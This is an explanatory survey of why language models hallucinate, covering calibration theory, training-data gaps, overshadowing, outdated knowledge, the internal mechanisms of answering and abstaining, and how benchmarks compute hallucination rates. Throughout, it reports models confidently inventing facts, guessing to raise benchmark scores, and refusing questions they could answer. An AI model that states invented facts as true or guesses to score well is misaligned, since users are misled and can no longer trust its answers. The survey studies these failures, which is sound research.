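The second half of the theorem describes a calibrated model that does almost as well as the bound allows, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the birthday example. This model memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the rest, so the bound doesn't imply that models must get singletons wrong. The unavoidable errors concern facts missing from the data (Type C), whereas errors about rare facts that the data do contain are Type A.

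### Whether models are calibrated

Models should be well calibrated after pretraining. If a model gave too much or too little probability to all the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training should find such an easy improvement. In OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, as expected, and less so after reinforcement learning.

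Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration extends beyond multiple-choice letters to the meaning of written answers. They asked each question many times and grouped equivalent answers, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They then compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was correct. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and when models reasoned step by step before answering. This supports the premise for base models, although the measure differs from the *δ* in the theorem.

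### Objections to the bound

The theorem applies to base models, while most people use models that have had further training. Kalai and his co-authors agree that hallucination is not inevitable in general. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. By the theorem, such a program must be badly calibrated, but this would hardly matter to a user. They argue separately that hallucinations survive later training because most tests reward guessing.

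Poorly calibrated models can still hallucinate, however. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident, which does not help users tell when a model is guessing. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that hallucination depends decisively on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under assumptions much like those of Kalai and Vempala, a model that gives such statements substantial probability will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone would not eliminate the problem. Their proof does not cover prompts, and it counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data could have contained it.

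The theorem also allows a model to abstain, but a calibrated model does so only as often as abstentions appear in its training text, and people rarely publish the fact that they don't know someone's birthday. Later training can change this behaviour. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave answers that fitted the entity 38.80% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, whether it makes an error therefore depends on how readily it answers.

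A further objection is that few real facts follow no pattern at all. In Kalai and Vempala's example, some people eat the same lunch every day, so a model that learns their habits will guess correctly more often. A version of their theorem allows some unseen facts to be more likely than others, but its guarantee weakens and eventually disappears as the differences in likelihood grow. The objection limits the theorem more than it undermines the mechanism. If a name and a home town narrow someone's job down to five equally likely options, a model that guesses will still be wrong four times in five.

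The bound also does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala expect the title of a published article to appear several times on the web, in indexes and on the authors' own pages. The singleton rate for article titles should therefore be low, so the bound does not predict that models will invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may do so because their capacity is limited and they have to store a great deal besides titles.

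### Experiments with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate directly, first in experiments with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, a perfectly calibrated model should have had a hallucination rate closer to 100%. These models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, which the theorem allows for.

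They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less. In another test, they kept the singleton rate at 27.65% but repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. This made the smallest T5 model less calibrated and cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

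The main result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiments don't isolate missing facts as the cause. The training sets had a fixed size, so a set with fewer singletons also had fewer different facts and repeated each one more often, which makes it easier to learn. The simple film models could also make errors by combining parts of two true records, such as one film with another film's director. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by pretraining a large model from scratch.

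To attribute an individual error to a gap in the training data, researchers must first establish that the fact was absent, which requires an open model. If the model's answer changes when the question is repeated, that is further evidence that it is guessing. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The most convincing test would be to add the correct date to the data, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears.

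### Falsehoods that models copy

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, but real training data contain many. If a third of the passages on a subject repeat a myth, a base model that has learned the distribution well will repeat it about a third of the time. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

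*TruthfulQA* tested language models for imitative falsehoods, which it defined as false answers that are likely under a model's training distribution. It used 817 questions in 38 categories, and most of the questions were about common misconceptions. It predicted that larger models would make fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as in multiplication, but more imitative falsehoods, because they would learn the distribution of human text more accurately.

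That prediction is a poor guide to current chatbots because, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, training after pretraining has reduced how often they repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised the question of whether tests such as TruthfulQA just measure general capability, in which case stronger models would score higher.

Scores on the benchmark are also hard to interpret. Bang and colleagues point out that some of its reference answers are wrong or outdated. A model could also choose correctly by preferring denials, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, such as "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues, for instance with false answers that also contain negations and hedges.

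A page that debunks the belief that ostriches bury their heads in sand contains much the same words as a page that repeats it, so finding those words in the training data is not enough to show that a model copied the myth. Someone has to read the matching passages and count how many assert the claim and how many correct it. Copying becomes more plausible if assertions outnumber corrections and the model gives the same false answer to differently worded questions. The strongest evidence would again come from changing the data, much as the OLMo developers did with the false knowledge cutoff.

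### Frequent associations that displace rarer ones

A model can also produce a falsehood that is absent from its training data, even though the data contain the correct fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named one way this can happen in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question sets several conditions, the model may respond to the one with the most common associations and neglect the others, so its answer mixes parts of different facts. They observed this even when every training statement was true, and traced it partly to imbalance in the data.

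*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that such errors become more frequent as models grow and as the dominant fact becomes more popular relative to the rarer one. The proposed reason is that models overgeneralise from the popular pattern. If this holds widely, making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, although larger models do remember more rare facts.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* looked for the effect in recent models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. The researchers wrote descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, then add that the person did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is Fermi, but special relativity is so strongly associated with Einstein that a model may choose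 him anyway.

Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Missing knowledge can't explain all the errors, because in many cases the model chose the wrong scientist even though it correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

The evidence that frequency was responsible is weaker. The companies behind these models don't publish their pretraining data, so the researchers could not count how often each association occurs in it. Their mathematical model predicts that a language model will favour a sufficiently common association, but it assumes that the details of the question don't change which of the two candidates the language model favours, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They say the assumption is meant for candidates that rarely appear together in the training data.

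Showing that overshadowing caused a particular error requires checking that the model gives the correct fact when asked about it alone, and that the wrong answer is the more common association in the training data. A further test is to replace the famous name with an obscure one and leave the rest of the question unchanged. If the error disappears, the famous name probably caused it. If the error persists, the model may have misinterpreted the question, for instance by missing a "not".

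### Facts that changed after training

Some false answers were once true, such as the name of a company's former chief executive. These resemble Type B errors because the training data supported them, but the sources were correct when they were written.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used dated Wikidata records to distinguish outdated answers from invented ones. Their 3,511 questions asked who owned a company or held a position, such as head of government or team coach, in a given year. For example, a team's coach might be A until 2020, B until 2023 and C after that. If a model whose training data end in 2022 is asked who the coach is in 2026 and names B, its answer was correct when its data ended. If it names A, its answer was already out of date by then. If it names someone who never held the job, it probably made up the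 answer, although the records may be incomplete.

A model can give an outdated answer even when the change happened before its training cutoff. When asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before September 2022, the cutoff date the researchers used for that model. Its training data may have mentioned Tuchel more often than his successors, in which case the error would also be an example of overshadowing.

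Models can give outdated answers with full confidence. In six models, methods based on uncertainty or signs of correctness were little better than chance at identifying facts that had changed. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity did much better, scoring between 0.80 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. A model can't have learned about events after its training ended, so the classifier presumably detects something related to change, such as how often the holder of a position changes.

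Newer training data don't fully solve the problem either. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models in *ViAdminShift* and found that at least 20 had information about the reform. When asked for the province of an old address, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. This rose to as much as 100% when the question specified a date after the reform. Without a date, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most models but answered only 41 of 80 questions correctly.

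Those questions included the name of the old province, which may have encouraged the old answer, so Phan and Nguyen also used 80 addresses without it. They put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. When models could reason and the date was in the question, 7 of 8 never gave the old province alone.

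Adding a date to the question can therefore help explain an individual error. If the model then answers correctly, it had learned the new fact but didn't use it by default. If the answer stays the same, the training data may have ended before the change. A developer's stated cutoff isn't enough to confirm this, because *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. For an open model, searching the data from every stage can show whether it included the new fact.

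## Errors that come from recall and guessing rather than from the data

A model can hallucinate even if its training data were adequate. It may fail to recall a fact it learned, or guess at one it never learned instead of abstaining. The Type A label marks hallucinations about facts that were in the training data, but it doesn't distinguish failed learning from failed recall, so researchers have to test the model to tell them apart.

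### Knowing a fact and still getting it wrong

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) devised such a test in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They ask a model a question six times, each time after three correctly answered examples. The model always picks the most probable next token in the first attempt and picks with some randomness in the other five. They conclude that the model knows the fact if all six answers are correct, and that it doesn't if none are. They exclude questions with mixed results.

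The researchers then repeat the questions the model knows well, using a different prompt, and count any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt changed. The ranges below cover three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and two sets of general-knowledge questions.

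| Change to the prompt | Errors on well-known questions, TriviaQA | Errors on well-known questions, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A request for factual and precise answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request for help, written in the voice of an invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story, with typing errors, about a weak student guessing in an exam | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong answers to other questions | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

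The first row is surprising, because the only instruction in that prompt is to be accurate. Simhi and colleagues later added a nearly identical request to all four kinds of prompt. It corrected 9–51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors on facts they didn't know. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of error need different remedies, and the gap between these rates is large enough to support that. But if nearly the same instruction can both cause and correct errors, its meaning probably isn't what matters. Some answers may be unstable under any change to the prompt. The first three altered prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

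These figures are shares of well-known questions, so they don't measure what fraction of all hallucinations occur even though the model knows the answer. The three models are also small and date from 2024.

Simhi and colleagues found that different models made these errors on mostly different questions. When they compared two models on questions that both knew, both models missed only 10–36% of the questions that either one missed. If misleading pages were the usual cause, models trained on similar web text should miss more of the same questions, so the low overlap points to something in the individual models.

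Failing all six attempts doesn't prove that a model never learned the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists the "reversal curse" among the known sources of error. Berglund, Tong and colleagues described it in a 2024 conference paper, where they found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Suppose the training data mention an obscure composer only in answer to the question of who wrote a certain hymn. A model might then name the composer when asked about the hymn, but not the hymn when asked about the composer. The six-answer test would class the second failure as ignorance, although the model can state the same fact in the other direction. The finding concerns older models and is not evidence about current ones, but it shows that whether a model "knows" a fact can depend on the question.

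### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model that lacks a fact can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Whether it declines seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's internal activity at the end of each name. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones.

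The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by strengthening them in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. With the unknown-name feature strengthened, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model hallucinate. For example, the altered model made up an answer to a question about an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, which the unaltered model had declined to answer.

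The features also affect recall. Models retrieve facts about a name through attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The heads that retrieve these facts attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the mechanism may matter less in larger models.

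*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Haiku was only continuing a text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but as a chat assistant it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name.

The researchers traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates by default. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

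This default can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson.

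If this mechanism is general, models should hallucinate most about subjects they recognise but know little about, and less about completely obscure ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognise names, offers some support, as it found that refusals became more common as recognition fell. However, some models never refused and always produced a confident biography, so their default to decline must be weak or absent.

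Anthropic's evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that worked often had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A model can also abstain when it knows the answer, so an "I don't know" doesn't always mean that it lacks the knowledge. In another note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Haiku correctly simplified the square root of 27 to 3√3, but when told to act as a preschool pupil, it said it didn't know.

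### An early push to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the information needed to find one. Just before a model writes its first token, it assigns every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention:

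Δ = *z*(answer) − *z*(abstain)

A positive Δ means the model favors answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of +3.25 and answered. The sign of Δ matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

Δ was lower on average for unanswerable questions, which shows that the models can partly distinguish them from answerable ones. But Δ was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The LessWrong post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

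Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decision to answer or abstain to a small group of model components, typically about 5% of the total. Those that push the model toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it toward abstaining act later and often can't reverse the preference that has already built up. Strengthening the later components by up to three times reduced wrongful answering from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%.

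Removing the components that favour answering mostly turned abstentions into answers, although on this account it should have made models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The account in which early components push towards an answer and later ones only weakly hold it back is therefore probably too simple. The study also covers only questions that the model should have declined, so it doesn't address errors like the Arctic fox one, where the model had the correct answer.

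A small classifier that used the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding whether to answer, and it cut wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. At least in these models, better use of existing signals could reduce both kinds of mistake.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a reason why later training hasn't removed this tendency to answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

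Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including tests of science, mathematics and software repair, scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its guidelines may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations, according to the paper. A developer who selects models by such scores will favour those that guess, and adding one test for hallucinations will do little to offset this. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame evaluations that count only accuracy.

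Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, the expected score has to be zero when *p* = *t*. This gives *t* = (1 − *t*)*k*, and therefore

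*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know 60 of the answers. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses on all of them and gets four right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
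|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Under ordinary scoring, the model with 36 false answers ranks first. Any of the three penalties reverses the order.

Some human exams already use such penalties, and researchers have long included them in hallucination tests. The proposal is new in stating the threshold openly and applying it to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. With a stated threshold, answering only when confidence exceeds *t* is the best policy for every version of the test. If the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on the undisclosed size of the penalty.

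The mathematics shows that guessing raises test scores, but not how much of today's hallucination this incentive causes. Developers don't necessarily train on the benchmarks they report, and raters or reward models might favour confident answers for other reasons. The most direct test would be to train the same model under each scoring rule, but the 2025 paper doesn't include this experiment. The code released with the *Nature* version, *Reproducing the experiments*, tests four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions, with different instructions about abstaining. This can show whether existing models follow such instructions, but not whether changing the scores during training would reduce hallucination.

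A more serious problem is that the remedy relies on the model's estimate of its own confidence. If a model is 95% confident in a false answer, even the 9-point penalty gives it no reason to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) similarly argues that telling models to refuse will be unreliable when their self-assessment is part of the failure.

Training models to refuse has a similar problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes recall-based errors, which draw on what a model recalls about the subject, from errors that don't. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks recall-based. After training on 1,000 errors that weren't recall-based, models refused only 28% of new questions that led to recall-based errors. After training on 1,000 recall-based errors, they still refused only 33%. Penalties should therefore work best for plain ignorance,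 such as an unknown birthday, and less well for recall-based errors.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says this harm varies too much between uses for that to be practical, and instead proposes explicit thresholds that may be arbitrary. Grading answers only as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" also leaves no room for minor errors or partial answers. A lawyer might find a tentative lead more useful than "I don't know", though a pharmacist might not.

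These objections limit what the remedy can achieve, but they don't justify right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards guessing even when a model's confidence is accurate. More capable models will still face this incentive because some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size, as OpenAI notes in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Search doesn't change the incentive either, because a model that finds nothing useful still scores more on average by guessing.

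### Errors that build on earlier ones

Once a model makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the context for everything it writes next. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested this with conversations that start from 950 questions on law, research, medicine and coding. A second model reads each conversation and asks a follow-up question, which the tested model answers with the whole conversation as context. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, so the researchers can check whether a false reference reappears.

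Hallucinations generally became more frequent in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the spread of earlier errors. Between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later. Because this is a share of the early errors, it doesn't measure how much of the later increase came from repetition. Follow-up questions may also be harder than opening ones, for instance because they ask for more obscure details.

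In coding, by contrast, hallucination rates fell over the turns, possibly because coding conversations move from broad requests to a specific piece of code that is already in the context. Errors therefore don't always accumulate as a conversation gets longer. However, the researchers judged each coding response as a whole instead of checking individual claims, so the coding trend isn't directly comparable with the others. Researchers could isolate the effect of earlier errors by replacing a false reference in the first turn with a real one, keeping the follow-up question the same and comparing the answers.

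The wrong-answer prompts of Simhi and colleagues come closer to such an experiment, because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves. With these prompts, the models made more errors on facts they knew than with any of the others. But the inserted mistakes were about other questions, so the models weren't building on a particular false claim. They may have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers. A user who notices a false statement might therefore do better to start a new conversation than to continue the old one, although neither study tested this.

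### What step-by-step reasoning can correct

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This can correct an error if the answer follows from the question or from facts the model can recall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The model processes the word as fragments such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

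Reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never learned. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, R1 invented one and attributed it to Harvard in 2005, but the real dissertation is from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Reasoning could still have helped R1 notice that it didn't know, but models don't do this reliably. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which neither larger models nor longer reasoning consistently improved abstention.

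Fan and colleagues found that reasoning reduced hallucinations in their conversations, but more reasoning effort didn't necessarily reduce them further. They also cite a 2025 finding that reinforcement fine-tuning, a common way to train reasoning, can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. This reduced caution could offset some of the benefit of better reasoning.

Even when a question contains all the information needed, a model can follow a familiar association instead of making the correct inference. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of someone who wants to use a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be at the car wash. The researchers wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind, in which a tempting option conflicts with a practical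 requirement. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%.

These errors are unlikely to come from missing facts, since the models surely contain the information that a car wash requires a car. Fan and colleagues would classify such mistakes as faulty reasoning, not hallucination, although the advice is equally wrong for the user. The differences between models should also be interpreted with some caution, because a GPT model wrote the scenarios, which may favor or disadvantage models from its own family.

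## What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate is a number of errors divided by a total, and benchmarks use different totals. In December 2026 the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, because the benchmark divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

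### Wrong answers to short questions

Let *c* be the number of answers that AA-Omniscience grades as correct, *p* the number it grades as partially correct, *i* the number it grades as incorrect and *a* the number of abstentions. Accuracy is *c* divided by the number of questions, *c* + *p* + *i* + *a*. The same four counts give three different hallucination rates.

| Rate | Formula | Claude Fable 5.2 | Question it answers |
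|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all questions | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | 12% | How often will someone who asks such a question get a false answer? |
| Wrong answers over attempted questions | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 12–13% | Once the model has given an answer, how likely is it to be false? |
| Wrong answers over all that were not correct | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 57% | When the model doesn't get the answer right, how often does it state a falsehood? |

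Jackson and colleagues use the last formula for what they call the hallucination rate. They also report a net score, which runs from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, and an abstention costs nothing.

Fable's figures follow from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67. Out of every 100 questions, it got 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. The other nine responses were partially correct answers or abstentions. Wrong answers therefore made up 12 of the 21 responses that weren't correct, or 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Of the answers Fable attempted, 13% were wrong if all nine other responses were abstentions, and 12% if none were.

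Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest rate on the benchmark's formula, 4%. The other two rates, which count wrong answers as a share of all questions and of attempted questions, also depend on how much the model knows. No model other than Fable had a net score above 64 on the leaderboard, so Carbon's accuracy was at most about 65%. At that accuracy, it would have answered 1.4% of all questions wrongly, and about 2% of those it attempted. At an accuracy of 10%, it would have answered 3.6% of all questions wrongly, but 26% of those it attempted (leaving out partially correct answers). Carbon's wrong answers therefore made up between about 1.4% and 4% of all questions. It gave fewer false answers than Fable, but also at least 14 fewer correct ones per 100 questions.

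The choice of formula can change how two models compare. When the benchmark launched in 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined to answer far more often. When they did answer, both models were wrong about half the time. Haiku's correct and wrong answers add up to only 38% of the questions, so it was almost certainly the model with the lowest attempt rate, 42%. In that case, about 52% of its answers were wrong, compared with between 49% and 56% for GPT-5.

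Declining to answer is valuable if something useful happens next. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku suit systems where the model passes hard questions to a search tool. The benchmark's rate is the right one for developers of such systems, but the share of attempted answers that are wrong is more relevant to a reader who sees only the finished answers.

The benchmark's rate also gives odd results at the extremes. A model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that the model that refused everything would also have a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. No model came close to refusing every question, but the third-lowest rate on the current version, 8%, belongs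 to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably knows few of the answers.

A rate like this divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. By the actual formula, the model answered 88% of the remaining 46% wrongly, or about 40% of all questions. That fits its net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 13, which was then the highest of any model, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

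All of these figures also depend on the prompt. The AA-Omniscience prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident and to treat abstaining as better than being wrong. Few users give such instructions, so the same models may well guess more often in ordinary use.

### Claims and whole responses

Ravichander and colleagues score longer answers by their atomic claims. For each response *y*, they calculate the share that the verifier found no support for:

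*f*(*y*) = unsupported claims in *y* / all claims in *y*

Their hallucination score is the average of *f*(*y*) over the responses in which the model answered. Fan and colleagues instead pool the claims from all responses and divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number their system could extract and verify.

Averaging the rates of individual responses can give a very different result from pooling all their claims. Suppose a model writes one answer with two claims, both false, and another with 18 claims, all true. The average per response is 50%, but only 10% of the pooled claims are false. Fan and colleagues reduce this difference by sampling five claims from each response, so that a long answer counts for little more than a short one. But their system extracts only claims that come with a reference, so false claims without one don't affect the rate.

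For code, Fan and colleagues judge whole responses, and they count a response as a hallucination if it even once installs a nonexistent package or version, imports something that doesn't exist, or calls a nonexistent function or argument. Checking each function call separately would have caused false alarms, because a web search can't find a function that the model defined earlier in the same response.

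A response-based rate is usually much higher than a claim-based one. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Claims in the answer | With 1% of claims false | With 5% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

If errors were independent, a model whose claims are 95% accurate would make a mistake in nearly two-thirds of its 20-claim answers. In practice they are not independent. A model that mistakes one person for another may get every detail of a biography wrong, and Fan and colleagues found false references that recurred later in a conversation. If every claim in the affected answers were wrong, only 5% of answers would contain an error. If the errors were spread evenly, every answer would contain exactly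 one. A claim-based rate of 5% therefore can't be converted into a response-based rate without data on how the errors cluster.

The claim-based rate is useful to an editor who will check a draft line by line, because it shows how much there is to correct. Someone who plans to run a program or send a letter unchecked needs the response-based rate, because a single error may cause harm. Averages that combine the two are hard to interpret. For example, Fan and colleagues' headline hallucination rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search is the mean of three claim-based rates and one response-based rate.

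The rate also depends on the standard a claim must meet. Fan and colleagues check whether the cited source exists and is correctly described, and then whether it supports the claim. When GPT-5.2 answered research questions with reasoning and web search, 6.4% of its claims failed the first check and 51.6% failed the second. Ravichander and colleagues look up only the titles of cited papers, a test that would have found few problems in those answers.

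### Counting refusals

Since the hallucination score covers only responses in which the model answered, a model can improve it by refusing difficult prompts. Ravichander and colleagues therefore report two more figures. The response ratio is the share of prompts that the model answered. The utility score depends on whether the model ought to answer:

- For a task it should answer, each response earns 1 − *f*(*y*) and each refusal earns 0.
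- For a task it should refuse, each refusal earns 1 and each answer earns 0.

The utility score is an average over all prompts. On tasks the model should answer, it equals the response ratio multiplied by one minus the hallucination score.

When asked to write biographies, Llama-2-70B had a hallucination score of 34%, against 51% for the smaller Llama-2-13B. But the larger model answered only 65% of the prompts, while the smaller one answered practically all of them, and the smaller model had the higher utility score, 0.49 against 0.43. Whether it was more useful depends on how much harm a false biography does, because the utility score treats a refusal as no better than an answer in which every claim is false. AA-Omniscience was designed to avoid that assumption.

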